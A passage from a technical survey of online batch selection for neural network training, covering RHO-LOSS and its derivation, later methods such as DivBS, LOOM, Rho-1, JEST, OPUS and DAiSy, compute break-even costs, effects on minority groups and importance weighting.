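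Katharopoulos and Fleuret want a less noisy estimate of the ordinary gradient, so they sample examples from the large batch with probability proportional to this bound and apply importance weights. Their algorithm switches selection off when the expected reduction in noise is too small to justify the extra computation. For the same training time, it lowered test error by 5–17% relative to uniform sampling.

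Loss and gradient norm often rank examples similarly, and with two classes the bound ranks them exactly as the loss does. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, therefore used the loss as a substitute for the gradient norm. By 2018 they considered the loss a rather poor approximation.

### Why hard examples are often bad ones

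Both scores measure how badly the model currently predicts an example's label, and a wrong label is hard to predict. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog". The better the model recognizes cats, the higher its loss on this photograph, and the loss stays high until the model memorizes the wrong label. Correctly labelled photographs become easy and drop down the ranking.

In a 2021 workshop paper, Mindermann and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the examples in three image datasets. The examples with the highest losses were overwhelmingly the mislabelled ones. When a tenth of the labels are wrong, a method that selects the highest-loss tenth of each large batch can fill almost every training batch with mislabelled examples. In the full 2022 study, a network trained on a noisy version of CIFAR-10 reached 85% accuracy with uniform sampling, 28% with selection by highest loss and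 23% with selection by highest gradient norm.

Always choosing the examples with the highest scores makes the problem worse. Katharopoulos and Fleuret's original method, which uses random draws and importance weights, reached 84% in the same test. Jiang and colleagues report that Selective-Backprop, which also draws at random, is robust to label errors.

Outliers are a less obvious problem. An example can have a correct label and still have a high loss because its input is unusual, and learning it may do little for test accuracy if similar inputs are rare. Mindermann and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 by keeping all the images from 20 classes and only 6% of the images from the other 80, so the 20 common classes supplied about 80% of the data. Selection by loss or gradient norm picked more images from the rare classes than uniform sampling did, even though test accuracy depended far more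 on the common classes.

Choosing easy examples does not solve the problem either. One method trains a separate model on holdout data and selects the examples on which that model's loss is lowest. This avoids mislabelled images but keeps selecting images that the main model has already learnt. On CIFAR-10 without added noise, the main model reached only 60% accuracy with this method, compared with 87% with uniform sampling.

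### Deriving reducible holdout loss

The ideal criterion for reducible holdout loss selection (RHO-LOSS) is how much training on a candidate example would lower the holdout loss. Mindermann and colleagues used Bayes' rule to estimate this reduction without a trial training step for every candidate.

Let D be the data the model has trained on so far, H the labels in the holdout set, and y the label of a candidate with input x. Two expressions give the joint probability of y and H:

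p(y | x, D) · p(H | D, x, y) = p(H | D) · p(y | x, D, H)

The left side predicts the candidate's label first and then the holdout labels, and the right side reverses the order. The right side can use p(H | D) without x because an input without its label teaches the model nothing about H. Dividing and taking logarithms gives

log p(H | D, x, y) − log p(H | D) = log p(y | x, D, H) − log p(y | x, D)

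The left side is now the improvement on the holdout set from learning the candidate. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, the right side is

(loss on the candidate after training on D) − (loss on the candidate after training on D and H)

Suppose the current model gives the candidate's label a probability of 0.2, and a model that has also learnt the holdout data gives it 0.8. We can then calculate, without training on the candidate, that learning it would make the holdout labels 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as probable and so lower the total holdout loss by ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

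Houlsby and colleagues made BALD practical with a similar reversal. The workshop paper by Mindermann and colleagues derives their score as a version of EPIG in which the labels are known, so the score doesn't require averaging over possible labels.

### Three approximations

The exact formula, like BALD, needs a Bayesian posterior, so Mindermann and colleagues made three approximations to obtain a usable score:

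- They train ordinary networks by gradient descent instead of updating a distribution over parameters.
- They train the second model only on the holdout data, so its loss on each example has to be computed only once, before the main training begins.
- They make this holdout model much smaller than the main model.

The practical score is therefore the main model's current loss on an example minus the stored loss of a small, fixed model. The score becomes negative if the main model learns to predict the example better than the small model does.

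The researchers measured the effect of each approximation by comparing rankings on handwritten digits with 10% random labels. The reference ranking came from an ensemble of five networks, trained to convergence after every selection. A rank correlation of 1 means an identical order, and 0 means no relation.

| Approximations in use | Rank correlation with the reference |
|---|---|
| One network instead of an ensemble | 0.75 |
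| Also one gradient step instead of training to convergence | 0.76 |
| Also a holdout model that is never updated | 0.63 |
| Also a holdout model with a quarter of the parameters | 0.51 |

The final score follows the reference only moderately well, partly because each version selects different data, which makes the models being compared diverge.

However, a closer approximation does not always train a better model. On CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels, accuracy was 88.6% with a fixed holdout model and 86.1% with one updated during training. The updated model learnt from examples chosen to suit the main model, and its own accuracy fell. Updating the holdout model can also lead the method to pick the same mislabelled example again. A training step on that example lowers both models' losses a little, so the difference between them can stay large. With a fixed holdout model, only the main model's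 loss falls, so the example's score falls too.

### Four examples compared

Suppose that a large batch contains four examples from a two-class problem and the model can train on only one.

| Example | Training loss | Gradient norm at the output | Holdout model's loss | Reducible holdout loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already learnt | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Mislabelled | 4.0 | 1.39 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
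| Outlier | 3.0 | 1.34 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Learnable | 1.5 | 1.10 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Loss and gradient norm both rank the mislabelled example first and the outlier second. Sampling at random in proportion to loss reduces the problem, but the mislabelled example still has a 47% chance of being drawn, compared with 18% for the learnable one. Choosing the example with the lowest holdout loss selects the one the model has already learnt.

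Only reducible holdout loss selects the learnable example. The holdout model wasn't trained on any of the four examples, yet it predicts the learnable example's label well, so the label must follow a pattern that the main model has not yet learnt. The holdout model fails on the mislabelled example because no correct pattern leads to that label, and on the outlier because the holdout set contains few inputs like it. Once training reduces the learnable example's loss to 0.35, its score is only 0.05 and the method selects other examples.

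### The 2022 experiments

Mindermann and colleagues tested RHO-LOSS on seven datasets. Five contained images: QMNIST (an extended version of MNIST), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CINIC-10 and Clothing-1M. The other two were for judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and whether film reviews are positive (SST-2). The method usually selected 32 examples out of 320. For CIFAR and the language tasks, half of the training data served as the holdout set, and every method trained only on the other half.

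The table gives final accuracies, then the number of epochs that uniform sampling and RHO-LOSS needed to reach a target accuracy. Each target is the highest of the study's targets that uniform sampling reached.

| Dataset | Uniform | High loss | Gradient norm | RHO-LOSS | Target | Epochs, uniform | Epochs, RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 90% | 61% | 91% | 80% | 79 | 39 |
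| CIFAR-10, 10% random labels | 85% | 28% | 23% | 91% | 75% | 62 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 42% | 42% | 61% | 52.5% | 133 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% random labels | 50% | 4% | 4% | 60% | 47.5% | 116 | 65 |
| CINIC-10 | 80% | 36% | 50% | 83% | 77.5% | 97 | 38 |
| CINIC-10, 10% random labels | 78% | 16% | 16% | 82% | 67.5% | 38 | 17 |
| Clothing-1M | 70% | 65% | 64% | 72% | 69% | 30 | 2 |
| SST-2 | 90% | 87% | 91% | 92% | 90% | 6 | 3 |
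| CoLA | 76% | 78% | 79% | 80% | 75% | 34 | 3 |

When the researchers corrupted labels, RHO-LOSS kept most of its accuracy, while accuracy fell sharply with the two older scores, loss and gradient norm. This was partly because the older scores favoured mislabelled examples. When 10% of labels were wrong, uniform sampling would pick 10% mislabelled examples on average. Selection by loss or gradient norm picked far more, and RHO-LOSS picked fewer. All the methods selected fewer images that the model already classified correctly than uniform sampling did. Wrong labels don't fully explain the older scores' poor results, because they also did badly on CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10 without added noise.

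RHO-LOSS had its largest gain on Clothing-1M, a dataset of over a million clothing photographs from the web. They are sorted into 14 classes, and many of the photographs are mislabelled. With a ResNet-50 network, RHO-LOSS matched in 2 epochs the best accuracy uniform sampling reached in 50. Its final accuracy was 72%, compared with 70% for uniform sampling. Averaged over five network architectures, it needed about 18 times fewer training steps.

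The saving in computation was much smaller, mostly because RHO-LOSS also ran forward passes on images that it then rejected. It needed 2.7 times fewer arithmetic operations to match the best accuracy of uniform sampling, counting the operations used to train the holdout model.

The holdout model need not be accurate or large. For Clothing-1M, one holdout model with 62% accuracy, trained on a tenth of the data, worked for all five architectures. In tests on smaller datasets, a holdout model with 21 times fewer parameters than the main model sped up training at least as much as a full-sized one. This is probably because even a weak model can assign a high loss to a label that contradicts the other data.

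RHO-LOSS does not need a separate holdout set either. The researchers split the training data into halves, trained a small model on each, and used each model to score the half it had not seen. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, RHO-LOSS then reached 90% accuracy in 47 epochs, compared with 177 for uniform sampling. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, where it reached 65% in 87 epochs instead of 142 and the final accuracies were nearly equal.

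*Bandit Guided Submodular Curriculum for Adaptive Subset Selection* (2025) reported a less favourable result for RHO-LOSS, which reached reasonably good accuracy within a few epochs but then improved little and finished below the best competing methods. The setup may explain part of this, because that paper trained the holdout model for 100 epochs, whereas Mindermann and colleagues stopped training theirs when its loss on unseen data was lowest, which usually happened early.

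### Replacing the holdout model

Deng, Cui and Zhu (2023), in *Towards Accelerated Model Training via Bayesian Data Selection*, objected that RHO-LOSS departs too far from the formula behind it and needs a new holdout model for every task. They replaced that model with CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions that can classify new images without further training. They also restored part of the Bayesian treatment by estimating a distribution over the parameters of the main network's last layer. Their score is

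α · E[log p(y | x, θ)] + (1 − α) · log p_CLIP(y | x) − log E[p(y | x, θ)]

where E averages over plausible values of θ, and α is a setting between 0.1 and 0.4. The last term is large when the main model predicts the label poorly, so it favours examples that the model has not learnt. The CLIP term penalizes labels that don't fit the image. The first term also penalizes labels that some plausible parameter values consider very unlikely.

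On CIFAR-100, the method reached 52.5% accuracy in 53 epochs, compared with 77 for RHO-LOSS and 133 for uniform sampling. Each epoch took 21 seconds, compared with 18 for RHO-LOSS and 14 for uniform sampling, but the total time was still the shortest, at about 19 minutes against 23 and 31. Replacing CLIP with the holdout model from RHO-LOSS made almost no difference on this dataset, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the Bayesian part of the method.

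The lead was larger on WebVision, a collection of web images with many wrong labels and very unequal class sizes. The method reached 61% accuracy on 200 of the WebVision classes, compared with 42% for RHO-LOSS and 26% for uniform sampling. CLIP's much broader training may account for some of this gap. Deng and colleagues warn that the method can fail on tasks where the pretrained model does poorly.

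### Redundancy within a batch

RHO-LOSS scores each example separately, so it can fill a batch with near-duplicates, just as choosing the examples with the highest BALD scores can. Mindermann and colleagues argue that this matters less for RHO-LOSS than in active learning, because one gradient step hardly changes the model. Learning one example therefore barely affects the scores of the others in the batch, and the next step uses new scores.

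Hong, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Diversified Batch Selection for Training Acceleration*, argue that redundant examples still waste places in the batch. Their method, DivBS, needs no holdout model. It represents each example by its gradient at the network's last layer and adds up these gradients over the large batch. It selects the example whose gradient has the largest inner product with this sum, then removes the sum's component along that gradient and repeats the process with what remains.

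Suppose the batch contains two identical examples with gradient (3, 0) and a third with gradient (0, 2). Ranking by gradient norm would select the two copies. DivBS starts with the sum of the gradients, (6, 2), whose inner products with the three gradients are 18, 18 and 4, so it selects one of the copies. Removing that copy's direction from the sum leaves (0, 2). The other copy now scores 0 and the third example scores 4, so DivBS selects the third.

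Hong and colleagues compared methods that trained on a tenth of each large batch. On CIFAR-100, DivBS reached 73.1% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for uniform sampling and 65.1% for selection by loss. Training on all the data gave 77.3%. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 13.9 seconds with DivBS, 13.2 with uniform sampling and 44.7 with all the data. DivBS is therefore faster than training on all the data but less accurate. It also narrowed the gap to RHO-LOSS and the method of Deng and colleagues but did not close it, so diversity does not fully replace the information in a second model.

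### Newer methods and tests on language models

Recent methods evaluate sets of examples or combine several signals. GREATS applies the gradient approximation of the ideal criterion to a whole subset. *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* explains how GREATS obtains all the required inner products in a single backward pass, without storing a full gradient for each example. *OT-CAL* (2026), a method for images, combines five scores from the forward pass, including the loss relative to the rest of the batch. The paper argues that different examples are useful at different stages of training, because the model masters the easy ones and may never learn the hardest.

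*Prediction-Oriented Subsampling from Data Streams* (2025) uses the candidate itself as the holdout data instead of a separate set. One version of its score therefore compares the model's loss on a label before and after a Bayesian update on that same label.

Chen and colleagues compared many of these methods while fine-tuning language models on four tasks: general knowledge questions, science questions, mathematics and programming. Each method selected 64 examples from a batch of 128. The table gives average scores over the four tasks, with their own method, LOOM, in the last row.

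| Selection | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All 128 examples | 54.2 | 68.5 |
| Random half | 52.6 | 66.8 |
| Highest loss | 52.8 | 67.0 |
| Highest gradient norm | 52.7 | 67.0 |
| RHO-LOSS | 53.7 | 68.0 |
| DivBS | 53.9 | 68.3 |
| GREATS | 54.6 | 68.9 |
| UDS, a 2025 method that also rewards diversity | 56.0 | 70.2 |
| LOOM | 56.5 | 70.9 |

RHO-LOSS beat training on a random half of each batch by about one point but did not match training on the whole batch. This gain is much weaker than the one on Clothing-1M, but here the method kept half of each batch instead of a tenth, and the fine-tuning data probably had fewer errors than images collected from the web.

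The researchers also found a flaw in methods such as DivBS, which select examples whose gradients match those of the whole batch. The batch includes the example being scored, so a large, unusual gradient partly matches itself. If three examples have gradient (1, 0) and a mislabelled one has gradient (0, 10), the batch average is (0.75, 2.5). When each example is scored by its inner product with this average, the mislabelled one scores 25 and the others score 0.75 each. LOOM instead compares each example with the average of the others, which gives the mislabelled example a score of 0 and the other three 0.67 each.

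To test this on real data, Chen and colleagues replaced 20% of the answers in the training data with answers to other questions. These mismatched examples made up 43.6% of the examples selected by loss, 27.5% and 29.8% of those selected by two gradient-matching methods, 15.2% for UDS, 9.8% for GREATS and 3.6% for LOOM. Unlike Selective-Backprop, LOOM computes gradients for all 128 examples, so each step takes about 5% longer than in ordinary training. It saves time only because the model reaches the final accuracy of ordinary training in 57% as many steps.

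### Effects on minority groups

A method that filters out unusual examples may also filter out data about small groups of people. Mindermann and colleagues raised this concern about RHO-LOSS and noted that the method could raise or lower these groups' share of the selected data. The model learns common groups sooner, which leaves more reducible loss in rare ones. But rare groups contribute little to the holdout loss, and a holdout model trained on few examples from them predicts them poorly, which lowers their scores.

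The evidence on whether RHO-LOSS neglects rare classes is also mixed. In the CIFAR-100 experiment with 80 rare classes, it selected somewhat fewer images from those classes than uniform sampling. But Deng and colleagues trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had 100 times as many images as its smallest, and tested them on equal numbers of images from each class. RHO-LOSS reached 62% accuracy and uniform sampling 56%, so RHO-LOSS did not sacrifice the small classes overall. Their own method reached 68%, and they attribute part of its advantage over RHO-LOSS to the holdout data, which had the same imbalance as the training data.

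Mindermann and colleagues suggest training the holdout model on data in which every group is adequately represented, so that selection takes all groups into account, but this can only be done for groups that the dataset identifies. LOOM has a similar limitation. When Chen and colleagues pooled their four training sets, LOOM gave too little weight to the smallest, which made up 5% of the data. Comparing examples only with others from the same source corrected this, but would not protect a minority dialect or an uncommon viewpoint that nobody had marked in the data.

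## The cost of selecting data, and results in large-scale pretraining

### The break-even point

The computation needed for online batch selection depends on how many candidates the method scores for each example it keeps. In an ordinary training step, the forward pass takes about a third of the computation. If an ordinary step takes 1 unit and the method scores n candidates per kept example, a step with selection takes 1 + n/3 units when the score needs only a forward pass. When the score needs each candidate's gradient, a simple implementation takes 1 + n units.

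| Candidates per example kept | Step cost, forward-pass score | Break-even share of ordinary steps | Step cost, gradient score | Break-even share of ordinary steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 60% | 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 38% | 6 | 17% |
| 10 | 4.3 | 23% | 11 | 9% |

If a method keeps one example in ten by its loss, each training step takes about 4.3 times the compute of an ordinary step, so the method saves compute only if it reaches the target in less than 23% of the usual steps. Reusing the forward pass of the kept examples lowers the compute per step only to 4 times that of an ordinary step.

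Scoring images with only part of the network can reduce computation further. *Partial Forward Blocking* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) runs each image through the first layers, discards images whose features are common, and finishes the forward pass only for the rest. A method that discards 40% of images after a full forward pass saves only their backward passes, which is at most two thirds of 40%, or 27%, of the computation. Partial Forward Blocking discarded 40% of ImageNet images and cut training time by 33%, while accuracy rose by 0.5%.

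### A test with fixed time budgets

In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) tested whether batch selection helps when the scoring counts towards the training budget. They pretrained a 120-million-parameter BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Each method had a budget of 6, 12 or 24 hours on a single graphics processor (GPU). Because running times vary between machines, they measured the time per step on one reference machine and multiplied it by the number of steps. They also lowered the learning rate on a schedule that ended when the budget did.

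The two selection methods were Selective-Backprop, which favours examples with a high loss, and RHO-LOSS, which favours examples whose loss is high after subtracting a holdout model's loss on them. The table gives validation loss, where lower is better, and average scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests.

| Method | Validation loss, 24 h | GLUE, 6 h | GLUE, 12 h | GLUE, 24 h | SuperGLUE, 24 h |
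|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 2.10 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 58.6 |
| Selective-Backprop | 2.18 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 | 58.5 |
| RHO-LOSS | 2.16 | 75.7 | 76.5 | 77.8 | 58.7 |

Neither method beat uniform sampling on validation loss. This was also true in 12-hour runs on three datasets: C4 (a large collection of web pages), books and Wikipedia, and a mixed collection that included code and scientific articles. On GLUE, both methods scored clearly below uniform sampling after 6 hours, but after 24 hours of training on C4 the differences were within the variation between runs.

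Stricter selection made the results worse. When Kaddour and colleagues tested RHO-LOSS by selecting each training batch from a large batch 2, 3, 4 or 10 times its size, validation loss rose with each increase. They therefore used a factor of 2 in the main comparison, which makes the break-even point much easier to reach than the factor of 10 in the original experiments.

They then repeated the 12-hour test on C4 without counting the time spent on selection, so that every method took the same number of steps. RHO-LOSS now chose from ten times as many examples as it kept, which took 5.3 times as long as ordinary training. Its validation loss was slightly better than that of uniform sampling (2.19 against 2.21), but its GLUE score was lower (77.2 against 77.8). Selective-Backprop had a loss of 2.23 and a GLUE score of 77.9. The time spent on scoring therefore explains only part of the failure,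 because the selected batches were hardly better than random ones even when that time was not counted.

### Why unfinished runs exaggerate speedups

Many reported speedups are measured by comparing a finished run with an unfinished one. Training usually starts with a high learning rate, which moves the model quickly but keeps it from settling into a good solution, and the loss often drops sharply when the rate is lowered near the end. A model halfway through its schedule therefore looks worse than it would if the schedule had been set to end there.

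Suppose a new method and ordinary training both run for 100,000 steps and end with a loss of 2.10. The new method's steps are quicker, so it finishes in 16 hours instead of 24. After 16 hours, the ordinary run still has a high learning rate and a loss of 2.25, so the new method seems to be 1.5 times faster. But an ordinary run scheduled to finish in 16 hours might have reached 2.12, which would leave the new method almost no advantage. Kaddour and colleagues found this kind of comparison in several papers whose methods they tested, including the one that introduced Selective-Backprop.

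Graphs that count steps instead of time create a different problem for batch selection, because they leave out the computation used for scoring. A method that halves the number of steps looks twice as fast on such a graph. But if it scores ten candidates for each one it keeps, it uses more than twice the usual computation, by the calculation above.

### The case for batch selection

Mindermann and colleagues anticipated the objection about the computation that selection requires. They proposed RHO-LOSS for settings where extra machines score the next batch while the main ones train, which saves time but not computation, and argued that many training runs can share one holdout model. Kaddour and colleagues accepted the argument about sharing, and did not count the computation used to train the holdout model or to compute its losses. The test that left out all computation for selection also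 answers most of the argument about extra machines, since the benefit of RHO-LOSS was still small.

A better defence is that RHO-LOSS had its largest gains on a different kind of data, web photographs with many wrong labels. In masked-word training, the label is the word that was in the original text, so there is no direct equivalent of a cat labelled "dog". However, C4 does contain low-quality text, and selection did not help there.

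The test was also small by the standards of language models. Kaddour and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold for much longer runs, and they did not test fine-tuning or pretraining on images. Later methods have tried to make selection worthwhile in larger models by choosing units smaller than whole examples, choosing the examples in a batch together, or reducing the compute needed for scoring.

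### Selecting tokens

A document can contain both useful and useless material, so Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) select individual tokens in *Rho-1*. Tokens are the words or word fragments that a language model predicts one at a time. When they tracked token losses during pretraining, only 26% of tokens went from a high loss to a low one. About half had a low loss throughout, and 11% had a high loss throughout.

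The method first trains a reference model on a small set of high-quality text. It then scores each token as in RHO-LOSS, but with the reference model in place of the holdout model. The main model processes the whole text but updates only on the 60–70% of tokens with the highest scores. Because the reference model was trained on curated text rather than a random holdout set, the score also favours tokens that resemble that text.

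The discarded tokens must stay in the text as context for the others, so the model processes them anyway and their losses come from the ordinary forward pass. A training step therefore takes about as much compute as usual. The main extra compute goes to training the reference model and running it once over the corpus.

Continued pretraining with token selection on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points across nine mathematics tasks, compared with training on every token. After fine-tuning, models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters solved 40.6% and 51.8% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. This matched DeepSeekMath, a specialized model pretrained on about 33 times as many tokens. On 80 billion tokens of general text, the average gain over 15 tasks was 6.8%. These comparisons count the main model's training tokens but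 not the computation used for the reference model. The method also used the curated mathematics data to determine what kind of text to favour, information that ordinary training on the same web pages lacked.

### Selecting image and text batches jointly

Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced JEST (joint example selection) in 2024. It chooses batches for training models that match images with captions. Such a model learns by distinguishing the right caption for an image from the other captions in the batch, so how much it learns from an example depends on the rest of the batch. For instance, it learns more from a photograph of a Labrador when the batch also contains one of a golden retriever than when it contains one of a truck.

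JEST starts with a batch five times the size it needs and scores examples in the same way, with a reference model trained on a small curated dataset. It builds the training batch in chunks, choosing each chunk based on how the remaining examples score alongside those already chosen. To reduce computation, a variant called Flexi-JEST scores images at a lower resolution and also trains on some images at that resolution.

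JEST matched a standard model with up to 13 times fewer training steps. Including the computation used for scoring, the best variant still needed almost 10 times less computation than the standard model. These results are far better than those for BERT, but JEST had a curated dataset to guide its selection and a very large, noisy pool of web images to choose from.

Udandarao, Parthasarathy and colleagues later used this kind of selection to train small image-text models, with a larger model as the reference. This method outperformed standard knowledge distillation, in which the small model is trained to copy the large one's outputs. Selecting data with the larger model therefore passes on some of what it has learnt, as well as filtering out bad data.

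### Matching gradients

GREATS scores a document by the inner product of its gradient and the gradient of a chosen target set. In *OPUS*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) point out that this assumes the model moves directly along the gradient, whereas the optimizers used for language models rescale or otherwise transform the gradient first.

Suppose the target gradient is (1, 1) and two documents have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 2). The plain inner products are 3 and 2, so the first document wins. If the optimizer divides the first component by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, the actual updates are proportional to (1, 0) and (0, 2). The scores are now 1 and 2, so the second document is the better choice. The OPUS score is

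U = η·⟨u, g⟩ − η²·⟨u, G⟩

where η is the learning rate, u is the document's gradient after the optimizer's transformation, g is the target gradient, and G is the sum of the transformed gradients already chosen for the batch. The second term penalizes documents that repeat what the batch contains. OPUS then samples at random with probabilities that rise with the score, because the target gradient comes from a small sample and is noisy.

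To save computation, the method compresses the gradients to a few thousand numbers per layer and scores only the first 512 tokens of each sequence. Those 512 tokens make up 2% of a training sequence for the smaller model in the main experiments and 8% for the larger one. The researchers report 4.7% additional computation.

They trained models with about 0.8 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of FineWeb, a large collection of web text, keeping half of the candidates at each step. For the larger model, trained with the Muon optimizer, average accuracy on ten benchmarks rose from 40.3% with random selection to 41.8%. They also report an eightfold reduction in computation for a model of this size. The runs used the same number of training tokens but not the same total computation, and they report the computation used for scoring separately. The target set consisted of web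 documents resembling the benchmarks' validation questions, so OPUS used information about the tests that random selection did not.

### How many candidates to score

Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026), in *OptiSelect*, worked out how much a gradient-based method gains by choosing from a larger pool. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the extra fall in the target loss from one step is approximately

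gain = c·σ

where c is the average of the selected scores, measured in standard deviations above the mean. It is 0.80 for the best half of the pool, 1.27 for the best quarter and 1.75 for the best tenth. Going from the best half to the best tenth therefore roughly doubles the gain but takes five times as many scores.

Dividing c by the number of candidates per example kept gives a gain per scored candidate of 0.40, 0.32 and 0.18. The gain is highest when the method keeps half, which agrees with the optimum Fan and colleagues derive of two candidates per example kept. In 15 pretraining runs, the selected scores were about as far above the mean as the formula predicts. This supports the assumed distribution of scores, but does not show that the predicted gains last beyond one step.

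The formula also shows that selection is useless when all candidates score about the same. Some optimizers, such as Lion, cause this problem. Lion keeps only the sign of each component of its update, and accumulated past gradients largely determine those signs, so different documents would produce almost the same update and score. AdamW, the most common optimizer for language models, preserves more of the differences between documents' updates.

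### Predicting the scores instead of computing them

A larger pool becomes worthwhile if scoring costs almost nothing. Fan and Jaggi (2026), in *DAiSy*, achieve this with a simple linear predictor that learns during training:

1. A separate pretrained network converts every document in the corpus to a list of 768 numbers, once, before training starts.
2. At each step, the predictor scores a pool of documents with a weighted sum of these numbers, and the language model trains on the documents with the highest scores.
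3. During every fourth backward pass, the program also computes how well the gradients of those documents match the target gradient. The predictor regularly updates its weights to fit these results.

The language model therefore never processes a rejected document. Fan and Jaggi estimate the additional computation at 5.6%, although reading the stored numbers for large pools also takes time. They trained models with 124 million and 720 million parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb. The target set contained training questions and answers from five benchmarks. The table gives results for the larger model, including those of a fixed method that chooses documents similar to the target set without using the model's gradients.

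| Selection | Loss on the target benchmarks | Accuracy on eight benchmarks | Loss on general web text | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.26 | 49.0% | 2.59 | 117 |
| Similarity, best of 4 | 3.08 | 51.6% | 2.71 | 120 |
| DAiSy, best of 4 | 3.04 | 52.4% | 2.71 | 124 |
| Similarity, best of 64 | 2.90 | 51.8% | 3.02 | 127 |
| DAiSy, best of 64 | 2.86 | 54.1% | 2.99 | 131 |

With best-of-4 selection, DAiSy reached the final benchmark loss of uniform sampling with 4.7 times fewer tokens, or 7.6 times fewer for the smaller model. The advantage remained after instruction fine-tuning. These results are strong evidence that online selection can save more compute in pretraining than it uses.

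But loss on general web text rose with every increase in selectivity. When Fan and Jaggi replaced the benchmark questions with a balanced sample of ordinary web documents as the target, DAiSy did no better than uniform sampling. DAiSy helps a model specialize in the target, but it cannot improve on a random sample that already resembles the target.

Much of the benefit also came from the target set rather than from following the model's progress. With the best of 4, selecting by simple similarity achieved most of the same gain. In another test, the target was a set of high-quality educational web pages. Uniform sampling from a collection already filtered for educational quality scored 52.2% on the eight benchmarks. DAiSy scored 53.1% with the best of 64, but only 51.7% with the best of 4.

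The compute figures also exclude the initial conversion of the corpus. Many training runs can share that work, but the conversion network is as wide as the 124-million-parameter model and has about as many layers. For a single run of that model with a large pool, conversion could take more computation than training. Fan and Jaggi trained each model only once, so they could not measure variation between runs.

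### Comparisons at equal computing time

Fan and Jaggi also tested MATES, which trains a small network to predict each document's value, and OPUS on the 124-million-parameter model. Uniform sampling finished in 28.8 GPU-hours with a benchmark loss of 3.52. After the same time, OPUS had reached 3.63 and MATES 3.57. Complete runs would have taken about 209 GPU-hours for OPUS and 77 for MATES.

This comparison has the flaw that Kaddour and colleagues described. Uniform sampling had finished its schedule, while OPUS had completed about 39,000 of 256,000 steps and its learning rate was still close to the maximum. OPUS would probably have looked better with a shorter schedule. Its slowness is still a serious problem, because each step took 7.3 times as long as an ordinary one. The originally reported figure of 4.7% may depend partly on the use of much longer sequences, of which 512 tokens are only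 a small part.

MATES did finish its full number of tokens, so the conclusion about it depends less on the schedule. Its average accuracy was 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for uniform sampling, and it used more than twice as much compute.

DAiSy also had failures. Fan and Jaggi trained a model on web text in six languages, half of it Chinese, with a target set that weighted the languages equally. When DAiSy chose the best of 16, it raised the share of Chinese to about 80%, and the losses for the other five languages got much worse. A target set of high-quality web pages in all six languages produced a more balanced selection and better results.

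The advantage also shrank when data were scarce. With only 10 billion tokens available for a run of 33.6 billion, uniform sampling repeated each document three or four times without harm. The similarity method repeatedly sampled a narrow set of documents and overfitted, as did DAiSy when its predictor gave too much weight to old results. Reducing the weight of old results faster prevented DAiSy from overfitting, and it still beat uniform sampling.

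### When to select during a run

Another way to reduce the computation needed is to select data only at some stages of training. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimated how much the final model's loss would change if one example were removed from the step that used it. They studied Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection.

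Examples from the very beginning of training had a large influence, those from the early-to-middle part had little, and influence rose again towards the end. The first examples cause large changes to the parameters, and later gradients are too small to erase them. Examples in the next stage cause smaller changes, and later examples with similar content make them redundant. Examples near the end have few later examples that could replace them.

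The researchers then selected batches by comparing gradients with those of a validation batch, keeping half of the candidates. Selecting only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from selecting throughout, with less than a fifth of the additional computation. Selecting only in an opening phase of less than 4% of the run gave about half of the improvement.

This result comes from one small model, and the best stages for selecting data may differ for other models and schedules. It does suggest that DAiSy could be improved. DAiSy starts selecting at step 2,500 because the gradient scores are unstable before then, so it may miss part of the stage in which selection matters most.

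## How unequal sampling changes what is learnt

### Sampling without a correction

When DAiSy selected mostly Chinese text, the model got worse at the other languages in its data. Any method that trains on some examples more often than others has an effect of this kind, because it changes the loss that training minimizes. Suppose a dataset has N examples, and example i has loss L_i and gradient g_i. If a sampler draws example i with probability P(i), the average gradient over many draws is

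Σ P(i)·g_i

With the probabilities held fixed, this is the gradient of Σ P(i)·L_i, a weighted average of the losses. Uniform sampling makes every weight 1/N, which gives the ordinary average. An example sampled three times as often as another has three times the weight.

A model that learns a single number by minimizing squared error on the values 0 and 10 settles at 5 under uniform sampling. If the sampler draws the 10 three times out of four, the model settles at 7.5.

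Reweighting the loss through unequal sampling can be an improvement. For example, RHO-LOSS rarely selects mislabelled examples, which few designers want to give full weight. But when the data already represent what the model should do well on, the reweighted loss is the wrong one to minimise.

### Importance weights

An importance weight cancels the change. It multiplies the gradient of each sampled example by

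w_i = 1/(N·P(i))

The average update is then Σ P(i)·w_i·g_i = (1/N)·Σ g_i. The probabilities cancel, so the average is the same as under uniform sampling.

The correction requires every P(i) to be above zero. A method that always keeps only the highest-scoring examples gives its other candidates zero probability, so weighting cannot correct for their absence.

Designers can also partially correct the bias by raising the weight to a power β between 0 and 1. Setting β = 0 leaves the bias in place, and β = 1 removes it. PER uses this method and increases β to 1 over the course of training.

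### Why gradient length is the best score for reducing noise

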